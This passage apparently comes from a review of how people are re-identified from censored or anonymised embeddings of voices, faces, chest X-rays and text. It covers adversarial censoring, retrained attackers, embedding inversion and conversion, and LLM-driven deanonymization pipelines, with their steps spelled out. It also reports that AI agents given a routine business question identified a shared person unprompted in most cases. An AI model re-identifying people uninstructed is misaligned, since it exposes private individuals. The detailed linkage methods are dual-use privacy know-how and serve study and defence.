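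The 2011 review also predates the neural networks that produce today's speaker vectors. Its reassuring figure of 2 in 15,000 came from a table in which the publisher had removed or coarsened the columns most useful for linkage. A hospital that releases unaltered speaker vectors has done nothing comparable, so it can't rely on that figure.

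## Does defeating one trained adversary prevent re-identification?

If a trained adversary fails to re-identify patients from a hospital's censored vectors, that may not be good evidence that nobody can. The most direct check comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who ran a closed-set and an open-set test on the same speech representations. Their censored encoder hid speakers' identities very well in the closed-set test, but no better than an uncensored encoder in the open-set test.

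### One encoder, two tests

Srivastava and colleagues used gradient reversal to connect their transcription encoder to an adversary that predicted who was speaking, and trained both on about 97 hours of audiobook recordings by 251 people. They made one version without censoring and two with it, setting the adversary's weight, α, to 0.5 in one and 2 in the other.

To make the adversary strong, they trained it for 15 passes through the recordings before censoring began. When censoring ended, they froze the encoder and trained the adversary for five more passes, then tested it on two new recordings from each of the 251 speakers.

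For the open-set test on 29 other speakers, the researchers used an x-vector system as the attacker and retrained it on the output of each version of the encoder. It scored 21,650 pairs, of which 997 were same-speaker pairs.

| | Ordinary audio features | Encoder, no censoring | Censored, α = 0.5 | Censored, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary names the right one of 251 speakers | 93.1% | 46.3% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
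| EER when matching 29 unseen speakers | 5.72% | 23.07% | 21.97% | 19.56% |
| Words transcribed wrongly | – | 10.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The stronger censoring cut the adversary's accuracy from 46.3% to 2.5% with little harm to transcription, but it made unseen speakers slightly easier to match. The EER fell for both men and women. Of the 997 same-speaker pairs, the attacker missed about 230 without censoring and about 195 with the stronger version. Someone who had measured only the adversary's accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the representation kept almost no information about the speaker.

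With only 29 speakers, a change of that size could be partly due to chance. The safer conclusion is that censoring did not make matching harder. All of the protection came from training the encoder to transcribe, which had already raised the EER from 5.72% to 23.07%.

Accuracy and EER can't be compared directly, because naming one person out of 251 is harder than judging whether a single pair comes from the same speaker. EER can be roughly converted to accuracy if the similarity scores of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs follow bell curves of equal width. An attacker with an EER of 23.07% would then pick the right person out of 251 about 10% of the time, and one with an EER of 19.56% about 15% of the time. So even on a common scale, censoring moved the two attackers' accuracy in opposite directions.

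Srivastava and colleagues also measured how tightly each of ten speakers' recordings clustered, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was −0.17 without censoring, and −0.05 and −0.09 with it. Censoring had apparently drawn recordings of the same person closer together, the opposite of its intended effect.

They suggest several reasons. The adversary had learned to name speakers, which is a different task from comparing them. Its network may have been too small, the 251 speakers too few, or the values of α badly chosen. The number of speakers seems especially important, because an encoder with 133.5 million parameters may learn to disguise those 251 voices without learning to hide voices in general. It might then fail to hide the hospital's patients, who would not be among the 251.

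The experiment can't show which reason is right, because the two tests used different speakers and different kinds of attacker. Running the x-vector attacker on new recordings of the original 251 speakers would help tell the two reasons apart. If it matched those speakers easily, the adversary had been a poor attacker. If it couldn't, the encoder had hidden only the voices it trained on. The study covered just one encoder design and one collection of English audiobooks, so it shows that the two tests can give such different results, but not how often they do.

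There is a little evidence the other way. In Yan and colleagues' flare-up task, censoring made unheard patients harder to match, but the test was very small.

### Starting again with a fresh attacker

The speech adversary could at least no longer do its own task, which was to identify the 251 speakers. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that censoring often fails to achieve even this. They trained small networks on simple tasks, such as telling whether a face is a man's or a woman's, while censoring other information, such as whose face it is. They then froze each encoder and trained a new attacker on its vectors. The attacker had labelled examples, half as many as the encoder had trained on, and could run them through the encoder.

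| Data and useful task | What the attacker predicts | Guessing | Uncensored vectors | Censored vectors | Censored vectors after "de-censoring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FaceScrub): gender | Which of 500 people | 1.42% | 33.65% | 30.23% | 40.37% |
| Faces (UTKFace): gender | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28% | 59.38% |
| Tweets: age | Author | 6.93% | 38.46% | 34.27% | 36.55% |
| Yelp reviews: rating | Author | 15.88% | 33.09% | 27.32% | 31.36% |
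| Health records: risk of death | Age group | 16.00% | 32.52% | 32.00% | 32.55% |
| Photographs: indoors or outdoors | Type of place | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56% | 19.71% |

Censoring made a large difference only for the photographs of places. For the 500 faces, censoring reduced the attacker's accuracy by about three points, and the attacker still did 21 times better than guessing.

The new attacker succeeded with exactly the same design as the censoring adversary because the encoder had stopped changing. Knobbout suggests that an adversary with many parameters may need more updates than it gets during training to become competent. While it performs badly, its large errors cause the encoder to make large changes that have little to do with the secret, and these changes keep the adversary from improving. Its low score may therefore only reflect its failure to keep up with the encoder.

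Censoring also did much worse in Song and Shmatikov's tests than in earlier work, which had tested its vectors with logistic regression. Logistic regression is a weaker attacker than the adversary the encoder had already learned to beat, so passing that test was little evidence that censoring worked.

The last column of the table comes from a second attack, which converts censored vectors into a more revealing form:

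1. The attacker trains a separate network to recognise the secret, for example to tell the 500 people apart, with no censoring at all.
2. The attacker runs the same photographs through this network and through the censored encoder, which gives two vectors for each photograph.
3. A small network learns to turn the censored vector into an imitation of the uncensored one.
4. A classifier learns to predict the secret from the imitation.

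This raised accuracy on the 500 faces from 30.23% to 40.37%, a gain of 10.14 points. The paper and its 2020 published version both give the gain as 12.24 points, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong, but the conclusion is the same either way.

The conversion uses nothing about the target except the censored vector, so it can't add information about whose face it is. The first attacker must therefore have missed much of the identifying information in that vector. The 40.37% is also higher than the 33.65% the first attacker reached on uncensored vectors, so even the "before" figures in such comparisons may understate what a vector reveals.

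Stronger censoring did not solve the problem. On the 500 faces and the tweets, it hurt performance on the useful task while the attacker's accuracy fell slightly or stayed the same. On the other set of faces and the Yelp reviews, it made the attacker more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suspect that the adversary had begun to dominate training and that censoring had become counterproductive. This resembles the speech result, in which the encoder with the heavier penalty had the lower EER.

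They also trained gender classifiers on faces of one race only, then tried to infer race from the vectors those networks produced for faces of four races. They were right between 60.8% and 62.0% of the time, almost the same as for a network trained on all the races. No adversary could have prevented this during training, because every face it saw would have had the same race label. By the same logic, a hospital's encoder trained only on healthy speakers might still produce vectors that reveal Parkinson's disease.

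A fresh attacker doesn't always do so well. Song and Shmatikov tried another kind of censoring, which penalises information about the original photograph as a whole as well as about the secret. It reduced accuracy on the 500 faces to 10.61%, or 16.40% after de-censoring, and barely affected the gender task. On a different set of photographs, however, it cut accuracy on the useful task from 77% to 30%. A fresh attacker could rarely identify Klein and Nabi's celebrity photographs after censoring, which is the best evidence that censoring can withstand a change of attacker.

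But all of these identity tests were closed-set, like the one Srivastava and colleagues' encoder passed, so Klein and Nabi's vectors could have the same weakness with unseen people.

### Retrained attackers on voices, faces and walking

Researchers have done much more of this testing on anonymised signals, which are altered recordings, photographs or movements that people can still play or view. These tests are only indirect evidence about censored vectors, because a disguised recording has to sound like speech and contain the words, which gives an attacker material that a vector may lack. They still show how much the measured protection depends on the attacker, and that finding carries over to vectors.

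Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, start with a hypothetical program that cuts every photograph into blocks and shuffles them in the same way each time. The shuffle removes nothing, and anyone who knows about it can undo it. But a face recogniser that has seen only ordinary photographs will fail completely on the shuffled ones, so the program will appear to give excellent protection.

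They tested ten ways of disguising faces on 1,000 celebrities. Most of their recognisers identified fewer than 30% of the faces under every method except one. They then retrained ArcFace, a face-recognition network, on disguised photographs of 9,000 other people. The retrained network identified more than 60% of the faces under three of the methods, including heavy blurring, and only three methods kept it below 30%. They found a similar pattern in recordings of how 57 people walk. A recogniser trained on ordinary walking did no better than chance against any of the disguises, and training it on disguised walking generally improved its results.

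Two face methods were exceptions. Retraining made no real difference against k-Same-Pixel, which is based on k-anonymity. Against CIAGAN, which replaces each face with a synthetic one, the recogniser trained on ordinary photographs did best. Hanisch and colleagues think the synthetic faces gave the retrained network little to learn from. Both methods replace the face, whereas blurring leaves a degraded version of it.

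No single recogniser was strongest against every method of disguise. Eigenfaces, an old statistical technique, did worst on ordinary faces but beat most of the others on blurred ones. The best mix of training data also varied. Against some methods that add random noise, a recogniser trained partly on undisguised data did better than one trained only on disguised data. A tester therefore can't just choose the best recogniser for undisguised data and retrain it.

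Voice researchers have retrained their attackers for years, and their experience shows that retraining once isn't enough either. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 contest in which teams had to disguise speakers while preserving their words and emotions. Each team also ran its system on about 104,000 recordings by 921 other speakers and trained the official attacker on the results. The organisers chose this kind of attack because they considered it conceptually the strongest known.

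They then invited other researchers to beat it. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams attacked seven of the anonymisation systems. The best attackers reduced the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its original value. A 44% reduction would lower an EER of 40%, which looks close to chance, to about 22%.

The winning methods were conventional. Against six of the seven systems, the best team took a network that others had trained to recognise ordinary speakers and adjusted it slightly using anonymised speech. One entry, which broke the rules by using an undeclared model, worked from the text alone. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that the contest had "overestimated" the protection, though the best anonymisation systems still kept the equal error rate (EER) above 25%.

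Attackers have continued to improve. For the 2026 contest, the organisers trained an attacker on about 9,000 hours of speech in which software had converted one person's voice into another's, then adjusted it to each anonymisation system. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* reports that this attacker achieved EERs of 16.85%, 14.33% and 21.28% against three systems from the Attacker Challenge. Undisguised speech has an EER of 3.91%, so the systems still give some protection, but much less than an EER near 50% would suggest. The new test also includes male-female pairs, which are usually easier to tell apart, and this may explain some of the difference from earlier results.

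The plan reports results for BM3, which transcribes speech and synthesises it again in another voice, without using the original pitch, loudness or timing. The attacker's EER was about 46% or 47% in French, Spanish and German, close to chance, but only 23% in English. This may be because the attacker was trained on converted speech from English audiobooks. If so, BM3 may not protect French speakers better than English ones, and an attacker trained on converted French speech might bring their EER down too. The conversion also made words harder to recognise, with a speech recogniser getting 22% of them wrong on average, compared with 6% for the original recordings.

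### An adversary that compares people

Srivastava and colleagues planned to replace their adversary with one trained to compare speakers, because a real attacker would compare speakers. The closest tests of this idea use chest X-rays. The shape of the ribs and lungs identifies patients so well that a network can tell whether two X-rays show the same person, even if taken years apart.

Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs*, built PriCheXy-Net, which warps each X-ray slightly. It is trained to preserve the signs of disease that one network looks for, while preventing another network from detecting whether the warped X-ray and a second, ordinary X-ray belong to the same patient. The matching network was already very good before this training began. The test was open-set because its patients were kept out of the training data.

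They then ran ten new attacks, each time retraining the matching network on warped X-rays. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a same-patient pair gets a higher similarity score than a different-patient pair. Chance is 50%, and unlike with the EER, a higher figure means a stronger attacker. The AUC was 81.8% for ordinary X-rays and averaged 57.7% for warped ones. A disease classifier's AUC fell only from 80.5% to 76.2%.

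Unlike in the speech study, the protection worked for new patients and survived retraining. The adversary was trained on the same task as the attacker, using data from thousands of patients, whereas the speech adversary was trained on 251 speakers. But this system produces images, so it is only loosely comparable to speech representations.

The retrained network was also a weak attacker, so its results on disguised X-rays are little evidence of whether the disguise prevents re-identification. It reached 81.8% on ordinary X-rays, while the matching network that Packhäuser and colleagues started from, which had the same design, had scored 99.4%. The retrained network may have been so much weaker because they retrained it on only 10,000 pairs.

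Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, attacked PriCheXy-Net again. They trained three attacker designs on both ordinary and warped X-rays from a pool of more than 18,000 patients, and reported whichever did best. The AUC was 97.4% on ordinary X-rays and 82.6% on warped ones. The original paper reported 57.7% on warped X-rays. If the scores follow bell curves again, an AUC of 82.6% implies an EER of about 25%, compared with about 45% for the original result.

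Paul and colleagues give a different reason for the gap. They say they matched X-rays from separate visits, while the original test matched a warped X-ray to its own source. But the original paper describes its same-patient pairs as two different images, and when Paul and colleagues did match warped X-rays to their sources, the AUC was still 78.4%. Stronger attackers are a more likely explanation. Paul and colleagues were also promoting a rival system and set up PriCheXy-Net themselves, so a third team's test would be useful.

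Even so, warping reduced the stronger attackers' AUC from 97.4% to 82.6%. Training against a network that compares people made new patients harder to match but left them far from anonymous.

The rival system, LAPIS, gives the closest evidence on censored representations because it censors a representation before producing an image from it. Its encoder turns an X-ray into 128 numbers at each of 1,024 positions. LAPIS separates these numbers into a small part meant to contain the patient's identity and a large part meant to contain the medical information. An adversary predicts from the large parts of two X-rays whether they show the same patient, while gradient reversal trains the encoder to make this prediction fail. Before releasing an X-ray, the system replaces the small part with a mixture from two other patients and turns the result back into an image.

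Paul and colleagues froze the encoder and trained new models to read identity from each part. The small part scored 0.943 and the large, censored part 0.712, where 0.5 is chance. When they trained only the division into two parts and not the encoder, the large part scored 0.869. Full training therefore removed some identity information but left plenty, even though its adversary was of the kind Srivastava and colleagues had recommended. Paul and colleagues write that the adversary is a training aid and that its accuracy "is not a privacy result".

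They also tried a version in which the adversary received only an average over the 1,024 positions. The released images were almost as useful for diagnosis, but attackers matched them to other X-rays of the same patient with an AUC of 84.9%, compared with 79.1% for the full system. Such an adversary cannot detect identity patterns that cancel out in the average, so training does not push the encoder to remove them.

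## How a vector is linked to a person, and what the attacker needs

A vector can contain plenty of identity information without including a name. Sweeney could join the voter list to the hospital records directly because they had columns in common. To match a vector to a person, by contrast, an attacker has to convert either outside information into a comparable form or the vector into something they can look up.

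Vectors are therefore only partly analogous to quasi-identifiers. A vector can be as distinctive as a combination of birth date, sex and postcode, but an attacker can use it only if they have a way to convert it.

One method is to predict ordinary quasi-identifiers from the vector, such as a patient's sex, age group and accent, and then look for people who fit. But if each prediction is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time. Even when all three are right, many people will fit them. The other methods use more of the information in the vector.

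### Running outside samples through the same encoder

The simplest method is to build a gallery of named people with the same encoder that produced the released vectors. The attacker needs access to the encoder and at least one outside sample of each target. Paid online access is enough, because the attacker only needs the encoder's output and doesn't need to know how it works or what the numbers mean.

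Voice researchers normally assume that the attacker has several recordings of each speaker and the same anonymisation system as the person who disguised the speech, as Tomashenko and colleagues do in the VoicePrivacy contests. In *You Are What You Say* (2025), Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues ran the contest's standard attack on three such systems. The average equal error rate (EER) was between 20% and 35%, and for some speakers it was as low as 2%.

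### Translating between encoders

An attacker without the right encoder may have a different one. Two separately trained encoders give unrelated numbers for the same face, so comparing their vectors directly doesn't work. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether a simple conversion would solve this. They ran the same photographs through two encoders, which gave two tables of numbers, X and Y, with one row per photograph. They then looked for the grid of weights W that brings XW as close as possible to Y:

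minimise ‖XW − Y‖²

The conversion W was fitted by ordinary linear regression on 70% of the people in each collection and tested on the other 30%, so learning it required no photographs of the targets. For two face-recognition encoders, ArcFace and AdaFace, conversion raised the share of searches that returned the right person first from 0.6% to 97.6% on a collection of 500 celebrities. After conversion, this share averaged 97% for face-recognition encoders and 71% for general-purpose image encoders.

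Those searches were probably too easy. Many people in one of the collections have only one photograph, so a search for them could succeed only if the gallery contained the same photograph, encoded by the second network. A real attacker would usually have a different picture. Rubab and colleagues also tested whether pairs of pictures showed the same person, which is closer to the real task. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of different-person pairs, converted vectors from face-recognition encoders matched 64% to 97% of same-person pairs, depending on the collection. Without conversion, they matched about 1%.

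To fit W, the attacker has to run some of the same photographs through both encoders. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement for text. Their method, vec2vec, uses only a pile of vectors from an unknown encoder and a second encoder that the attacker controls. It trains networks to convert both kinds of vector into a shared format and back out into either one, under three constraints:

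- A competing network tries to tell converted vectors from real ones, and the converter learns to fool it.
- A vector converted to the other format and back must end up where it started.
- Vectors that were close together before conversion must still be close together afterwards.

Many conversions would satisfy one of these constraints, but few satisfy all three. When Jha and colleagues removed the third constraint, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to zero.

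They tested the method by converting a text's vector and checking whether the closest of 8,192 vectors from the other encoder came from the same text. When the encoders were built on different underlying networks, the closest vector was from the same text 82% to 100% of the time for questions and encyclopedia passages like those used in training, and 1% to 60% of the time for hospital records. These figures overstate how well the method would link people, because an attacker would normally have a different text by or about the person.

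The method needs a lot of vectors. In one test, it found the right match 81% of the time after training on 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, but only 1% of the time with 10,000. Training is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. A clinic's file of a few thousand patients would probably be too small for this version of the attack. This limit may not last, since *mini-vec2vec* (2025) already does the same task with a simple linear map. Neither method has been shown to work on voice vectors.

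### Reconstructing the text

With text vectors, the attacker can also try to recover the original words and then search for those. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested this on encoders that OpenAI and Mistral sell and on an older public one, GTR. They used a method called vec2text, which Morris and others published in 2023:

1. A network trained on millions of texts and their vectors guesses the text behind a stolen vector.
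2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder and compares the result with the stolen vector.
3. A second network uses the difference to revise the guess. Elaasar and Lopes allowed up to five rounds of revision.

They tried to recover 800 texts of each of several kinds and counted a success only if every word was right:

| Encoder | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
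| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The attacker has to know which encoder produced the vectors and be able to run texts through it. Training the two networks for the OpenAI encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, but the trained networks work on any vector from that encoder.

All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of "What are the early symptoms of Parkinson's disease in older adults?" The health-related ones were questions and requests to a chatbot, not patient notes, and Elaasar and Lopes think their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover. Recovering a two-page clinical note word for word should be much harder. But an attacker may not need every word, since a name or an unusual job could be enough to identify someone. The study didn't measure how often the reconstructions got such details right.

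*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares this kind of attack with newer ones such as Zero2Text, which skips the training, has a language model propose sentences and checks them against the stolen vector. All the reconstruction attacks in the comparison need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Vec2vec needs neither, but it recovers less. Jha and colleagues converted the vectors of 50 company emails and then tried to reconstruct the text. For the best pair of encoders, a language model judged that the output for 80% of the emails revealed something, such as a name, a date or a lunch order.

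Reconstruction is less of a concern for the voice clinic, whose averaged speaker vectors probably contain little of what the patients said.

### The words that a disguised voice still says

Some identifying information survives because nobody tried to remove it. Voice anonymisers, for example, change how a person sounds but deliberately preserve the words. Gaznepoglu and colleagues attacked three systems that worked very differently, and found that two speakers who had read aloud from books on unusual subjects remained easy to recognise under all three.

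To test how well the words alone identified a speaker, the researchers trained the language model BERT to judge whether two transcripts came from the same person. They used the original transcripts, which a perfect voice disguise would leave intact. The average equal error rate (EER) was about 35%, only slightly worse for the attacker than the EER of the standard attack on the disguised audio. The EER was 1.6% for a speaker reading a book about the Catholic Church, 16.8% for one reading a cookery book, and 50.1%, no better than chance, for one whose text mentioned regiments and officers only occasionally.

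The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of volunteers reading audiobooks, and Gaznepoglu and colleagues trace the result to how the collection was put together. The attack mostly matched passages from similar books. Researchers who test voice disguises on LibriSpeech may therefore be measuring the books as well as the voices, and the result is weak evidence of how recognisable people are from their own words. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the standard attacker in their contest doesn't exploit similarities in what people say. Aloradi, Gaznepoglu and colleagues (2025), in *VoxATtack*, have since built one that uses both the sound and the text.

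People talking freely may reveal more about who they are than people reading novels aloud. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio* (2025) notes that phone calls, interviews and meetings contain many utterances by the same speaker, which gives an attacker much more text to compare. It recommends paraphrasing the transcript before generating the disguised speech.

A censored vector can have the same gap. However well Srivastava and colleagues had hidden the speaker, the cloud service would still have had the speaker's words. The voice clinic can avoid this problem by having every patient read the same passage.

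### From text to a name

Three further studies show what an attacker can do with text that contains no names. The attacks target text rather than vectors, but two of them use an encoder, so they also help to estimate the risk to stored text vectors.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used linkage as a benchmark for text that someone has tried to anonymise in *A False Sense of Privacy: Evaluating Textual Data Sanitization*. They split each original record into single facts, picked three at random, and reworded them to imitate what an acquaintance might know. An encoder then compared each fact with the facts in the anonymised records, and the attack selected the record with the most matches. The records were real conversations with ChatGPT and patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions.

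| How the text was anonymised | Medical records correctly linked | Conversations correctly linked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 92% | 97% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal details | 79% | 82% |
| A language model removed details, then paraphrased | 70% | 74% |
| A language model repeatedly guessed personal attributes and removed the clues | 54% | 65% |

Even the strongest of these methods left more than half of the records linkable. It looked for eight attributes, including age, sex and occupation, and like any list of quasi-identifiers, it missed identifying facts that weren't on the list. 39% of the links were correct when the attacker knew the first three facts in a medical record, which usually include age and sex, compared with 64% when the attacker knew the last three, which are often facts such as lab results.

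Xin and colleagues also generated artificial records with differential privacy. These records hid much more information, even at ε = 1,024, where the formal guarantee is worthless. But a language model answered only 42% of the exam questions correctly with these records, compared with 44% with no patient description.

The three facts in this test came from the record itself, so they were always true. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used two separate sources. They started with 987 people who had linked their LinkedIn page, a professional profile, from their account on Hacker News, a technology forum. They deleted the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tried to find each person's forum account among about 89,000. The attack has four stages:

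1. **Extract.** A language model summarises what each profile reveals about the person.
2. **Search.** An encoder turns the summaries into vectors and finds the 100 closest accounts.
3. **Reason.** One language model picks the likeliest of the 100, and a stronger one checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker keeps only matches above a chosen level of confidence.

Lermen and colleagues fix the attack's precision, the share of its guesses that are right, and report its recall, the share of people it correctly identifies. For comparison, they adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix attack to 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

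| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Two more tests split each Reddit user's comments in half and matched the halves. When comments about films were split by forum, the full attack identified only 2.8% of 9,781 users at 99% precision. Most users had mentioned just one or two films in both halves. At 90% precision, the attack identified 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. When 5,000 users' comments were split by date, with a one-year gap between the halves, the attack identified about a third of the users at 99% precision.

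In a separate experiment, a language model with web access searched for the real names of 338 Hacker News users, again after the researchers had removed direct identifiers. It correctly named 226, or 67%, and was wrong 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Searches this cheap are likely to raise both factors in El Emam's risk formula.

The people in these tests were easier to find than most, because they had once linked their accounts openly. Lermen and colleagues also made sure that everyone they searched for was in the pool. When they simulated a pool containing only one in 10,000 of the people they were looking for, the attack still found about 9% of those who were there, at 90% precision.

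The adapted Netflix attack did so badly partly because it was used on data it wasn't designed for. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with the classical method on the original Netflix ratings, using pools of 1,000 subscribers. Given eight slightly wrong ratings, both identified about 99% of people. Given two, an agent running GPT-5 identified 79.2%. The paper reports 56.0% for the classical method, but that version allowed dates to be off by only 14 days, and some were off by up to 21. With a 21-day allowance, the classical method reached 60.2%. An agent running Claude 4.5 did worse than either version, at 53.3%. On structured data, then, language models add little unless the attacker knows very little about the target. Their main advantage is being able to work with ordinary prose.

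Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 anonymous search histories that AOL, an internet company, published in 2006. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could support with public records. The researchers had chosen these 40 histories from about 1.6 million because they repeatedly mentioned places, jobs and interests, so the 25% success rate does not apply to ordinary users. From 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, the agent identified one person.

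Agents sometimes re-identified people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small artificial tables with one person in common and asked a routine business question. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to 7%. A researcher who gives an agent the hospital's file and another dataset could therefore identify a patient by accident.

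Both groups used models released in 2025, so attackers can probably do better now.

Lermen and colleagues' search stage is the most relevant to someone who has stolen only text vectors. The thief could summarise what they know about a person, run the summary through the same encoder and look for the closest vectors. The recall of 26.3% at 90% precision probably overestimates how well this would work, because the researchers encoded summaries written to bring out identifying details, whereas a real database would hold vectors of ordinary notes or messages. The reasoning stage, which raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%, needs readable text, which the thief would first have to reconstruct from the vectors. Elaasar and Lopes's results are therefore important for linkage too.

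### When the attacker can't make the comparison

An attacker needs more to link a vector to a person than to link two tables, where the second table is enough. A publisher can try to withhold some of what the attacker needs. European law takes this into account, because it considers only the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. Withholding can provide real protection, but most of it depends on circumstances that may change after the release.

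An attacker who has no access to the encoder can't compare vectors directly or use most methods of reconstruction. This protection ends if the encoder leaks or someone offers it as an online service. It weakens if the attacker obtains recordings paired with their vectors. A patient who kept a copy of their recording and obtained their own vector would have one such pair, and an employee might have thousands. Without any pairs, the attacker would need something like vec2vec, which has worked only on text and needed tens of thousands of vectors in its published tests. A small set of vectors from a secret encoder is therefore hard to link to people today, but the hospital can't take back the copies if a better method appears.

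**No outside sample of the same kind exists.** An attacker with the right encoder but no recording of the patient has nothing to encode. This protects chest X-rays better than voices, because few people post their X-rays online, though another hospital may have some. The publisher doesn't control this condition and may never learn that it has ended, which for a voice can take only one podcast appearance. The condition hardly helps for text, since Lermen and colleagues matched career profiles to forum comments by having a language model summarise both.

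A publisher can change the encoder for each release so that people who receive two files can't join them by comparing vectors directly. Rubab and colleagues cite Bhatta and others, who argued that retraining a face encoder makes old vectors useless, much like changing a stolen password. That argument is undermined by linear conversion, which lets an attacker who can run a few photographs through both encoders translate the old vectors into the new format. Changing the encoder also doesn't protect files already released, which anyone with the old encoder can still attack.

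It takes less work to keep the encoder and apply a different secret transformation each time, such as a rotation. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested several such schemes in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*. Companies could use these schemes to stop staff from searching documents they aren't allowed to see. The schemes worked well in normal use, but an attacker with a few hundred pairs of original and transformed vectors could recover the originals of the other transformed vectors.

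So few pairs are enough because a rotation of a 192-number vector is a grid of 192 × 192 = 36,864 weights, and each pair gives the attacker 192 equations. 192 independent pairs therefore determine every weight. Adding noise or a mild distortion makes this harder, but the transformation has to keep similar vectors close together or the file becomes useless, and the attacker learns that regularity. Nouyep and colleagues assumed that the attacker got the pairs by colluding with the company storing the data. Two releases about the same patients might supply pairs without collusion, since rows with the same rare diagnosis probably belong to the same person.

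**The system uses the vector once and discards it.** A voice login might compute a vector, compare it with the stored one and delete it a second later. Only someone who intercepts it in that second can attack it. This is the most durable of the four conditions, because better encoders and new podcasts can't help an attacker once the vector is gone. But the vector and any copies must actually be erased. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that attackers can reconstruct vectors that a common type of database has marked as deleted but not yet erased, and logs and backups may contain copies. The stored vector used for comparison also remains, as does every vector in the hospital's file, which researchers need to keep while they study it.

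## What score counts as a pass

Suppose the hospital uses linkage as its test. It gives an attacker the right encoder and outside recordings of its patients, and the attacker reaches an equal error rate (EER) of 20%. The vectors conceal the patients' identities better than undisguised voices would, but far from perfectly. Whether the file is safe depends on how many people the attacker has to search, how the risk varies between patients, and what else the attacker knows about them.

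### The size of the gallery

At the EER threshold, this attacker keeps the right person as a candidate with probability 0.8 and each wrong person with probability 0.2. In a gallery of 10, about two wrong people remain, and an attacker who picks at random from the remaining candidates is right 36% of the time. With the same vectors and the same EER but a gallery of 1,000, about 200 wrong people remain and the attacker is right 0.4% of the time, so the vector alone is rarely enough to identify someone.

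Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, measured the effect on real voices. They disguised recordings from Common Voice, a large public speech collection, and gave the attacker the same disguising system to train on. From one utterance, the attacker picked the right speaker 77% of the time among 20 people and 21% among 10,000, while the EER barely changed.

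The 21% success rate among 10,000 people isn't obviously the safer result. Guessing would be right 5% of the time among 20 people and 0.01% of the time among 10,000, so the attacker did about 15 times better than guessing in the small gallery and 2,100 times better in the large one. A low percentage of a large gallery can also be a lot of people, as in the attack on Chrome's Topics.

A hospital can usually test only a small gallery, so it needs some way to forecast what would happen in a big one. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, built a model for this, starting from tables. People whose records look the same to the attacker form a group, and every group yields one correct match on average, whatever its size. The share of people correctly matched is therefore the number of different groups in the gallery divided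 by the number of people. If group i makes up a share πᵢ of the population, the expected result for a gallery of n people is

κ(n) = (1/n) × Σᵢ (1 − (1 − πᵢ)ⁿ)

The bracketed term is the chance that the gallery contains at least one person from group i. As the gallery grows, a larger share of the people added belong to groups it already contains, so κ drops.

Nobody knows all the shares, so the model summarises them with two numbers. One is the entropy, the average information, in bits, in what the attacker knows. The other is the "tail complexity", which is higher when more of the population belongs to rare groups. The researchers choose the two numbers that best fit accuracy measured in small galleries, then use them to calculate accuracy in a larger one.

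Rocher and colleagues tried this on 476 accuracy curves. Of these, 400 came from exact matching in tables, including censuses, surveys, browser settings and artificial data. Another 18 came from lists of phone apps, shopping baskets and calls, and 58 from published experiments in which a trained model matched faces, movements, phone contacts or writing styles. The mathematics strictly covers only exact matching, because in learned matching a person's vector changes from one sample to the next. The researchers justify using it for learned matching by how well it fits the curves.

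It fits less well there. This is the typical forecasting error, in percentage points:

| Size of the tested gallery, relative to the real one | Exact matching | Learned matching | Learned matching, forecast picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.1 | 10.2 | 19.1 |
| One hundredth | 12.2 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| One thousandth | 29.0 | 23.4 | 28.7 |

A test on 30 people therefore gives the hospital very little information about a gallery of 30,000. Face recognition and writing-style analysis were about equally accurate among 100 people, but the writing-style method loses most of its accuracy once the gallery exceeds somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people. The model predicts that the face recogniser would still pick the right person 62% of the time among all 7.53 billion people. That forecast extrapolates from a test on 1 million faces to a gallery about 7,500 times larger, so the exact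 figure deserves little trust, but the difference between the methods is large enough to matter.

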